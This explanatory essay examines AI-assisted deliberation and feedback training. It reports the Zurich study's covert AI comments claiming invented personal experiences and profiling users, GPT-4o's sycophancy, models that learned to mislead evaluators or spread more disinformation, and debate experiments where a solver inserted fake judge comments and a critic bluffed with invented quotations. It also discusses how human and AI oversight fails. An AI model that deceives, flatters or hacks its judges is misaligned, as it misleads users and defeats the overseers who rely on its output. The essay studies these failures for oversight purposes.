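An experiment by University of Zurich researchers lacked two separate safeguards, labelling and consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to change it. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, but the researchers did not. The moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025.

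Some of the comments claimed experiences that no AI system can have, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. When someone says she has lived through an assault, her account is partly testimony, and readers may rightly give it more weight than an abstract argument. A label would have mattered a great deal here because it would have told readers that a language model invented the account, so it was not evidence of anyone's experience.

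The researchers also used an AI system to guess some users' age, gender and political views from their earlier posts, so that the comments could appeal to them personally. A label on each comment would not have revealed this profiling, and nobody had asked the users whether they wanted to take part.

The researchers argued that disclosure would have spoiled the experiment and that the public needs to know how well hidden AI persuasion works. This defence has some merit, because people who hide AI accounts for worse reasons won't disclose them either. But researchers can ask for consent without revealing who is a machine. For example, participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments knew they were in a study.

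The researchers said they had checked each of the AI system's comments before posting it. This human review was done by the team running the experiment, and the people whose opinions were at stake had no say. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

Consent matters most for people who join a discussion or whose case someone is deciding, as in the AI Arbitrator's rule that both parties must agree. On Mill Street, residents who refuse the AI mediator should get a table without one, and the florist should be able to have an officer decide her appeal without an AI draft. She would have little real choice if refusing meant waiting a year for a ruling. But consent shouldn't give a veto to everyone an AI system contradicts. The person who posted the false ambulance claim, for example, shouldn't be able to block a correction by refusing to deal with AI.

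### Which controls does EU law require?

If Mill Street were in the European Union, the AI Act would make some of these controls legal duties. The Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them in their work. Those duties depend largely on whether a system is "high-risk", a legal category that includes certain uses in courts, dispute resolution and elections.

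The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates for most of these duties.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Providers must let people know that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployers must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if they publish it without human review or editorial control | 2 August 2026 |
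| Providers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| Human oversight, logs and other duties for high-risk systems in courts, dispute resolution and elections | 2 December 2027 |

FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the original deadline for the high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, refers to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities. A court already using a drafting system could have nearly four more years before it must comply.

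The duty to tell people about an AI system covers labelling but not asking for their consent. This duty did not yet apply when the Zurich researchers ran their experiment.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies AI systems used in courts by how directly they contribute to the decision. A system that drafts a judge's reasoning and decision is high-risk, even in small claims. A system that only transcribes a hearing or arranges the evidence into a timeline without evaluating it is not. If a judge writes the decision first and an AI system then points out factual questions she hasn't addressed, the system can qualify for an exemption, provided it doesn't suggest the answers. The law thus makes it easier to use AI after the judge has formed her own view.

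The same distinction applies outside the courts. Recital 61 of the Act extends the high-risk category to alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. It adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A system like the AI Arbitrator would almost certainly be high-risk if an arbitration body used it in the EU.

The florist may have less protection than the contractor, because the permit office is part of the city administration and may count as neither a judicial authority nor a dispute-resolution body. The amending regulation gives tools that assess permit and licence applications as an example when it discusses bias outside high-risk systems. Her appeal could therefore fall outside the oversight duties, even though losing it might ruin her business. She would then have similar protection only if the council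 adopted such rules voluntarily.

The elections category is narrow too. If the city held a referendum on closing Mill Street, a chatbot that one campaign used to win voters over would be high-risk, but a neutral chatbot that tells people where and when to vote would not. The Commission's examples don't include an AI mediator in a citizens' assembly.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The article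 does not require this two-person check for draft judgments.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign competent people to this work, inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions, and keep logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short in a dispute. If the florist's case reached a court eight months after the ruling, the log showing how the system had misread her file might already be gone. The council should keep the logs until her last chance to appeal has passed.

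### Does a nominal reviewer give false assurance?

Human oversight may reassure people more than it should. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about AI once somebody is watching it.

Reviewers may hand their work back to AI. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded model answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

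Legal scholars have related doubts about the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether making overseers aware of automation bias is enough, since the bias also depends on how a system is designed and where people use it. An officer with ten minutes per appeal can know about the bias and still sign the draft. *Judges-in-the-loop?* concludes that overseeing high-risk decision systems is too big a task for judges who review each output alone. A judge sees one case at a time, so she may never notice that the system makes the same mistake in every tenth case.

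A reviewer who checks in name only can also make the evidence for staged deployment unreliable. Suppose the drafting system makes a serious error in 4% of cases and the reviewing officer notices only one in ten of these errors. The chance that 300 live cases produce no recorded serious error is then about 30%. The council might widen the system's role on the strength of that record, although the true error rate is much higher than the record suggests. If the officer noticed eight in ten of the errors, the chance of a record with no serious errors would be less than one in 10,000.

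EU law creates a similar problem for labels. Its duty to label AI-generated text doesn't apply once a person has reviewed the text. If the council counted a quick glance as review, its readers would lose the label and get almost no checking in return.

Removing the reviewer would not make the florist safer, because then nobody could stop a bad draft. The council should instead ask for evidence that the review is real. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't count as a control. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what she has authority to decide, what should make her intervene, whom she turns to, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

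The council still can't tell from paperwork whether she reads the file. It could check with planted errors, as the AAA could with its arbitrators, and use the result to correct the promotion test. If she catches 60% of the planted errors, and real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones, 300 cases with no recorded error put an upper limit of about 1.7% on the true error rate, instead of 1%.

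The council should also have somebody else check many cases for repeated mistakes that no single reviewer would see. If it can't pay for that, it should keep the system in a smaller role. If the officer only has time to sign the drafts, the council should tell the florist that the AI system is deciding her case.

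## How does a jury's feedback change an AI system?

Suppose the residents of Mill Street rate an AI-written correction about ambulance access as unhelpful, and several explain that its link leads to the council's front page instead of the plan. The AI system can rewrite that correction with a link to the plan. It can also keep writing the same way but submit fewer corrections, for example by holding back any draft that links to a front page. Or its developers can use the ratings to train the language model, which will then write differently for everyone, including people in other cities who never rated anything.

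Residents can undo a bad rewrite by rejecting it, and developers can remove a bad filter. A change to the model is harder to inspect, because training alters a huge number of connection strengths at once and none of them alone is a rule about links. X uses ratings in all three ways.

### Rewriting one note

X launched Collaborative Notes in February 2026. When one of its top writers requests a note on a post, X's model Grok drafts it, and contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. Once a draft has at least five ratings, X can score it, and Grok may write a new version. The system readily replaces a draft that has Not Helpful status, but has strict requirements for changing a note that already has Helpful status. The status becomes final after two weeks without changes.

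*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers every such note up to 5 May. The data include 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts. Raters gave 211,850 pieces of feedback, only about one in twenty of which included a written suggestion. About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim in the note, 21% were about policy (typically that the post needed no note), and 16% asked for more context. Another 5% objected to AI systems writing notes at all.

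Grok adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31.3% of those about wording, but only 4% of the objections to AI and 1.2% of the moral or personal judgments. The paper's summary says that factual corrections and added context were the most likely to be adopted, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The researchers used a version of Grok to decide whether a new draft had adopted a suggestion, in full or in part, so the rates also depend on that model's judgment.

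The pattern makes sense, since Grok can replace a bad link without taking sides. But it also shows that contributors have less control over the wording than over the verdict, because they can vote a note down but the AI system selects which of their suggestions to use.

Both the last version of a note and its best version scored higher on average than the first. Using the best version tends to overstate improvement, because the highest of several uncertain scores will usually beat the first even if nothing has improved. To find out which suggestions helped, the researchers looked at the 285 revisions, about 3% of the total, in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion and both versions had a score. Scores rose by an extra 0.08 to 0.09 when Grok had adopted a challenge to a claim, a comment on policy or an edit to the wording, on a scale where 0.40 is the usual threshold for Helpful status.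 Criticism of sources, the kind Grok adopted most often, had no clear effect. It is unclear what adopting a comment like "note not needed" would involve, since the system went on to publish another note.

Some of the improvement may be luck. If one first version scores 0.10 and another 0.30, the study's estimates imply that the lower one will gain about 0.13 more from its next revision. De and colleagues attribute this to weak notes having more room to improve. But a draft whose first few raters happen to be harsh will also tend to score better next time, even if nobody improves it. X could test this by having Grok redraft a random sample of notes without seeing the suggestions, much as the Habermas Machine study did with some of its group statements.

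### Why so few Collaborative Notes reach the public

Only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached Helpful status, compared with 9.0% of notes by people and 14.1% of notes by AI writers working alone. It is unclear whether the 1.8% is a share of versions or of posts. If it is a share of versions, about 345 versions reached Helpful status, on at most 3.3% of the posts, so the rate for Collaborative Notes is much lower than the other two either way.

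The main reason seems to be a shortage of ratings. Half of the Collaborative Notes had five raters or fewer, even counting all their versions. The median was 12 raters for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. A note generally needs ten ratings to reach Helpful status, so most Collaborative Notes had almost no chance, however good they were.

Revision makes the shortage of ratings worse because X treats each new version as a new note that starts with no ratings. Of the people who rated a first version, 40.9% also rated the second. If twelve residents rate the first ambulance note, about five will rate the next one, and it will need five new raters to reach ten. A revision can lower a note's chances of being shown even if it improves the note.

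The raters were also more active and more politically polarised than people who rated other notes. They averaged 936 ratings each, compared with 252, and their polarisation makes agreement harder to reach. The posts may also have been difficult or obscure, since 76.5% of them had no other note from a person or an AI writer. The low success rate is therefore weaker evidence against the AI notes, and the few that succeeded often covered posts that would otherwise have had no correction.

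De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward from one version to the next. If five residents rate both versions and their average rating rises from 0.4 to 0.7, X could assume that the residents who didn't return would have raised their ratings by a similar amount. But the people who return may be unusually pleased, because X tells contributors when it has adopted their suggestions, and someone whose suggestion was just adopted is probably more likely to come back and approve the result.

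### Choosing what to submit

SpaceXAI's Community Writer mostly uses ratings to decide which notes to submit and which to withdraw. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* describes how the system uses ratings at each step.

A small neural network chooses the posts. SpaceXAI trained it on past posts from the same feeds, each labeled by whether any note on it, from a person or an AI system, had become Helpful. The network uses the post's text and age, its views and reposts, and the author's followers and record of earlier notes, so it learns about the audience as well as about misleading posts. If few people see a false claim about the clinic, the network is likely to discard it, because a note on it will probably never get ratings from ten people.

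Once the system has a draft, a specially trained version of Grok predicts whether raters will find it helpful. The system runs this prediction five times and accepts weaker drafts on posts where more users want a note. Another filter, which needs no special training, is given the Community Writer's 100 latest Helpful notes and 100 latest failures, with instructions to reject drafts that repeat a specific mistake. If raters have just rejected several notes that link to front pages, this filter can reject the next one without any retraining. Once newer notes push those failures off the list, the filter can no longer use them.

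After the system submits a note, a statistical model predicts whether it will fail. The model uses counts of the ratings and of the reasons people gave, with separate counts for raters at each end and in the middle of the bridging algorithm's scale. SpaceXAI trained it on snapshots of past notes at various points during their first 30 ratings, so that it could make predictions early. The system deletes notes predicted to fail. It also drafts new versions of its unsuccessful notes after one hour and three hours, but this rarely works. In June 2026, it redrafted notes on about 36,000 posts, submitted new versions on 1,363 of them, and got Helpful notes on 78.

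These filters could reinforce their own mistakes. The list of recent failures includes deleted notes, so three harsh raters can cause a deletion that later counts against similar drafts. The choice of posts could have the same problem. The Community Writer produces about half of all Helpful notes, so any kind of post it skips will probably get fewer of them. The next round of training data would then make such posts look even less promising. There is no published evidence that this has happened. SpaceXAI could check by writing notes on a random sample of discarded posts and leaving a few failing notes up.

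Selecting among drafts can greatly change what readers see without changing the model that writes them. In *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 drafts for each post by combining notes that volunteers had already proposed. A second model, built from 2.1 million past ratings, predicted how a random jury of raters would judge each draft, and software picked the one with the best predicted score. In an experiment on 100 posts, people preferred the chosen note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time, and 61.5% of the time they rated it more helpful than an AI summary written without this selection. The same kind of simulated jury could supply the reward for training a model.

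### How training turns choices into rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model gives each text a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts which text people will choose. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of texts A and B. This is the logistic function of the difference. If leaflet A has a reward of 1.2 and leaflet B has 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula predicts that people will choose A about 69% of the time. Adding ten to both rewards would change nothing. Developers adjust the reward model until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible under the formula. If 90% of residents had chosen A, the difference would have to be about 2.2.

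With this formula, the reward model learns the same difference of 0.8 from two very different neighbourhoods. In one, every resident finds the leaflets similar and picks A 69% of the time. In the other, 69% of residents strongly prefer A and 31% strongly dislike it.

Developers then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training writes text y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model would have written it. Both averages are over texts that the model in training writes. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. The best possible result has a simple form:

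π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the starting model writes only leaflets A and B, each half the time. With β = 1, the trained model writes A 69% of the time, which happens to match the residents' choices. With β = 0.2, it writes A 98% of the time. A weak penalty therefore makes the model write the majority's preferred leaflet almost every time, so the 31% who prefer B almost never get it.

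A strong penalty means the model learns less from the ratings, but without one it could drift towards texts unlike any that residents compared. The reward model has to extrapolate to predict how people would rate such texts, and its predictions may be far too high. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes one remedy, which is to collect new human feedback on the updated model's writing and use it to refine the reward model. Developers can repeat this cycle, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also explains, but each round needs more human judgments.

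### Rewarding agreement across a divide

Li and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) for Community Notes in 2025. A reward model would predict the ratings that many different kinds of raters would give a note. Software would then combine these predictions as the bridging algorithm does. The reward would be the resulting note intercept, which is the part of a note's support that raters' usual allegiances don't explain.

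Suppose a model starts by writing equally often the two kinds of note from the earlier example, taunting and plain, and developers train it with β = 0.1.

| Reward | Taunting note | Plain note | Share of plain notes after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.75 | 38% |
| Note intercept | 0.30 | 0.55 | 92% |

The model learns to taunt more often when its reward is average approval, because taunting pleases the larger camp. It nearly stops taunting when the reward is the intercept instead. This gain comes from how the software combines ratings and doesn't require more raters, so a company could get some of it just by changing the formula. The company would still need raters from both camps and a rough idea of who usually agrees with whom.

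Predicting individual ratings first also lets developers see which raters probably won't find a draft helpful. The predictions have to preserve uncertainty, however. If a rater has a 60% chance of finding a note helpful, a simulated jury that always picks the most likely answer will count her as a certain supporter. *Supernotes* found that this inflated the scores, so its jury drew each rating at random according to its predicted probability. For 70% of the posts that the model hadn't seen in training, the jury picked the note that people had rated highest.

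Li and colleagues worry about dull notes as well as persuasive errors and discouraged volunteers. They expect that a model trained only to raise its predicted score would quickly settle on a safe, bland style. They suggest adding a reward for notes that are new in style, framing or research. This reward would need careful tuning, because a large one would encourage the model to write odd notes.

Too many notes could also exhaust the raters, and RLCF can't learn without their ratings. If a false claim reappears nearly word for word, X could reuse an already approved note, which would reduce the number of ratings needed. But a small difference between two posts can make an accurate note misleading, so Li and colleagues ask whether people should be able to vote against a note's match to a new post separately from the note itself. They also want to group near-identical drafts so that raters see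 a few different notes instead of five variations on one.

The bridging algorithm itself may need changes, since X calibrated it on notes written by people. Li and colleagues worry that it could give too much weight to the polish of AI-written text. A person who phrases a note neutrally has often tried to be fair, but a language model can produce the same tone without that effort.

### What developers have built since

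SpaceXAI has built something close to the proposal. It trained CN Grok, the Community Writer's writing model, on Community Notes data to learn what people had found helpful. SpaceXAI has not said which training method it used or whether it rewarded the model for agreement across camps, so it is too early to call this RLCF.

It is also unclear how much the special training helps, because the company reports results for the whole Community Writer, which combines CN Grok with an ordinary version of Grok and several filters. On a random 10% of posts, the system may submit a note from each model. Comparing those pairs could show whether raters prefer CN Grok's notes, although the two notes would compete for the same raters and both would have passed the filters.

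Collaborative Notes could be another source of training data. In Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, describes the feature as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback". The published accounts describe how suggestions change a note, but not whether X has used those suggestions to train Grok.

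The name RLCF now has a second meaning. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses it for training a model to predict which of two items a scientific community will receive better, as measured by citations. A paper can collect many citations from one school of thought while rival schools ignore it. This version of RLCF rewards popularity and has nothing like a bridging algorithm, so a company that says it uses RLCF should also say how it combines the feedback.

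Outside developers may not be able to build their own version with X's data. X (2025) forbids them in its developer agreement to use its content or programming interface "to fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API*, dates the ban to 4 June 2025 and thinks X probably wanted to keep the competitive value of its posts for itself. The agreement defines content so broadly that the ban probably also covers the public files of notes and ratings. The ban probably doesn't cover small models, such as the network that chooses posts, and SpaceXAI has published the code for training its own.

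This weakens the case that all AI writers on X compete on equal terms. The Community Writer follows the same rules as the others, but its operator could train a large language model on years of volunteers' ratings, while a university would apparently need X's permission to do the same. The restriction also limits what outsiders can check. Li and colleagues, who include X staff, called the open data a unique testbed for new training methods. Researchers can still analyse the data, but they can't freely train a rival to CN Grok to see what a different reward would do.

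### Whose feedback counts?

A training method that weights every rating equally gives more weight to people who submit more ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) finds that the most active 1% of Community Notes raters provide 23.1% of all ratings, and the most active 10% provide 61.5%. On average, someone in the top 1% therefore gives about 54 times as many ratings as someone in the bottom 90%. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) similarly reports that about 20% of raters give roughly 80% of the ratings.

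The bridging algorithm doesn't remove this imbalance. As *Two Fault Lines* points out, very active raters do most to shape the scale on which the algorithm places everyone. The algorithm also has little data on people who rarely rate, so its estimates for them are unreliable. A simulated jury can draw members equally from all raters, as the one in *Supernotes* does. But its prediction for a resident who rarely rates still relies on a rough estimate of her views and on what more active people with similar estimates have liked.

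Active raters may give more useful feedback. In Collaborative Notes, suggestions from people who rated a lot were associated with slightly larger improvements, while suggestions from people with extreme political leanings were associated with smaller ones. Whether the imbalance is a problem depends on whether raters are supplying evidence or deciding on the public's behalf, a distinction Coyne draws for RLHF in general. If the city needs evidence about whether an ambulance lane exists, it should welcome experienced people who check the plan. But when raters decide for the public what a good leaflet sounds like, a few enthusiasts have no right to outvote everyone else by rating more leaflets.

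The same jurors can also start rating differently. In September 2022, the program introduced Rating Impact, which scores people on how well their ratings match a note's eventual status. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) finds that raters with minority views then moved towards the majority, and that controversial material received relatively less engagement. Raters may have started to predict the outcome instead of giving their own opinion. If so, an algorithm that looks for agreement between camps will overestimate it, and a model trained on the ratings will learn from feigned agreement. The timing doesn't prove that Rating Impact caused these shifts, because other things changed that autumn. According to Purnell, the program was a small American pilot until November 2022, when it began showing notes to the public.

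*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that after a note is shown to the public, support for it grows among raters who share its viewpoint and falls among those who oppose it. The split is sharper for notes that are later removed from under the post. Training an AI system on a note's first status could therefore reward the same text that training on its final status would penalise.

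AI writing could drive some raters away. Suppose 80 residents approve of 80% of a system's leaflets, and 20 who dislike AI writing approve of 40%. Overall approval is 72%. If those 20 stop rating, overall approval rises to 80%, and the developers may believe that their latest training worked. The city could guard against this mistake by including the same ten old leaflets in every round of ratings, since a rise in those leaflets' scores would mean that the jury had changed.

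## Does repeated feedback make an AI system more truthful or only more convincing?

Ratings can also rise without any gain in correctness because an AI system has learned to exploit its jury's systematic errors. This is called judge hacking. Training reinforces whatever the jury accepts, so if the jury reliably accepts some kind of false statement, the system will produce more of it. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because the training procedure has no measure of truth apart from the jury's verdicts.

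In the best-documented case, feedback made an AI system more accurate at first and less accurate later, but the judge was another AI system. There is less evidence on human judges, and it is more disputed.

### How approval and accuracy come apart

Suppose an AI system writes corrections about the Mill Street closure. At first, 70% are sound, 29% contain an obvious error, and 1% contain a polished error, such as a false claim with a link to a real but irrelevant traffic report. The residents accept 80% of the sound corrections, 20% of the obvious errors and 95% of the polished ones. Each round of training makes each kind of correction more or less common in proportion to how often residents accept it.

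| Round | Sound corrections | Polished errors | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 1% | 63% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 80% |
| 20 | 69% | 31% | 85% |
| 30 | 29% | 71% | 91% |

For the first few rounds, feedback makes the system much more truthful, because it removes the obvious errors. But the ratio of polished errors to sound corrections grows by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, in every round, so the polished errors eventually outnumber the corrections. Approval rises throughout, so a council that watched only the approval rate would think the system was steadily improving.

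Testing the residents beforehand would have given little warning, because they judge 79% of the original corrections correctly and polished errors are too rare at that stage to affect the figure. The outcome depends on whether they accept any kind of false text more often than true text. If a critic could lower their acceptance of polished errors to 60%, those errors would die out.

In real training, residents' acceptance rates change, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model slows the drift. Training also can't reinforce a trick until the system happens to use it.

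### An experiment with human evaluators, and its flaws

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this effect with human evaluators. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer or program came from a model before or after training.

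| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2% | 46.7 → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5% | 41.0 → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. On the stories, the models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and that failed in ways the evaluators' own tests didn't catch. The researchers had rewarded the models for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

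Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that bugs in the set-up may explain much of this. The software cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could recognise a correct answer only by how the argument sounded. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

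When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with full stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They then went back to the shortened stories with the newer model, which learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The shortened stories therefore can't fully explain the original result. The researchers didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, and they still think that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

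The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It suggests only that a model may learn to sound right when it can't find the right answer and its judge can't check. That could easily happen outside a laboratory. If neither the AI system nor the councillors can tell whether the forty assumptions in the traffic simulation hold, training on the councillors' verdicts can reward only how the argument sounds.

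### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the case doesn't prove that the ratings alone were responsible.

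OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. Such trials measure, among other things, how often users click thumbs-up, and the update had also trained the model to earn those clicks, so a trial can't easily show when users are approving of worse answers.

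OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who asks whether to quit her job may give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up and regret following it a month later, but by then her rating is already in the training data. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the same statement (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), so a small shift towards flattery could affect many decisions before anyone noticed.

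### Models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models directly on an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty characters who chose between two versions. One method trained each model on the versions most of the audience preferred, and the other also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. The researchers then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content, and human evaluators checked how well it did.

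The table gives some of the results for the second method.

| Model and task | Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Qwen, elections | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Llama, sales | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, social media | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

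The paper's summary reports the first row as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but amounts to about three more posts per hundred. The summary also says that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, but in the paper's tables those figures belong to different models. Harmful behaviour increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation had been most common before training.

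El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the later description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), so training on a simulated audience also made the model more persuasive to a real one. But its rate of misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 percentage points, far too little to explain the preference. Most of what it learned about pleasing customers was apparently something other than lying. A system can therefore become more convincing without becoming much less truthful, and approval alone isn't enough to tell how much its persuasiveness and truthfulness have each changed.

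### Training with and without a critic

Debate is supposed to help by making false claims harder to defend. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found in 2024 that judges are more accurate when developers train the debaters, but each debater had to defend an assigned answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the AI system choose its own answer and measured whether its answers improved.

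The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team never updated. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The model in training started with a slightly lower score but soon overtook the judge.

In the simplest condition, a solver called Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. The researchers ask the judge eight times, and Alice's reward is the fraction of times it accepts her answer, so six acceptances give her 0.75. In the debate condition, a critic called Bob first reads the solution and argues against it. His reward is one minus Alice's, so he receives 0.25 if she receives 0.75. The same model plays both roles and trains in both. For comparison, the researchers also train a model directly on the true answers,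 which they otherwise use only for measurement.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on test problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| AI judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic's gain, from 72.63% to 74.74%, closed about 45% of the gap to training on true answers, which reached 77.30%. It matters more that the gain lasted, because developers without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and could easily train a model well past its best point. The 72.6% in the table is the accuracy if they stop at exactly the right time.

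Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to correctness:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If Alice then learns to persuade the judge to accept 68 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones, the share of her answers it accepts rises from 75% to 93%, but the coefficient falls to 0.25. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when Alice worked alone and held up much longer when she faced a critic.

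Without a critic, Alice's tricks became crude. Its solutions included fake comments from the judge or from Bob, who wasn't taking part. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, Alice still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but did not develop the same tricks.

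The result comes from only eight training runs: three with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with true answers. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that the critic raised peak accuracy, but describes this figure as overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in judge hacking. A run without a critic at the same lower rate would help separate the critic's effect from that of slower learning.

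### When the critic hacks the judge

A critic can exploit a judge too. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce this kind of hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words kept the hacking from dominating, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and used bold text for emphasis. A tight limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

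Telling Bob to be honest made little difference. His usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious errors. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did, because conceding reduced his reward. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism helped the weakened judge produce nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge had without a reply, although Alice's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations. The extra turn brought no benefit with the normal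 judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also found no benefit from rebuttals, but it tested only single verdicts and left open whether rebuttals help during training.

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. These findings are compatible. Suppose a harsh critic makes the judge reject half of all right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Right answers still earn five times as much reward as wrong ones, so the solver keeps improving.

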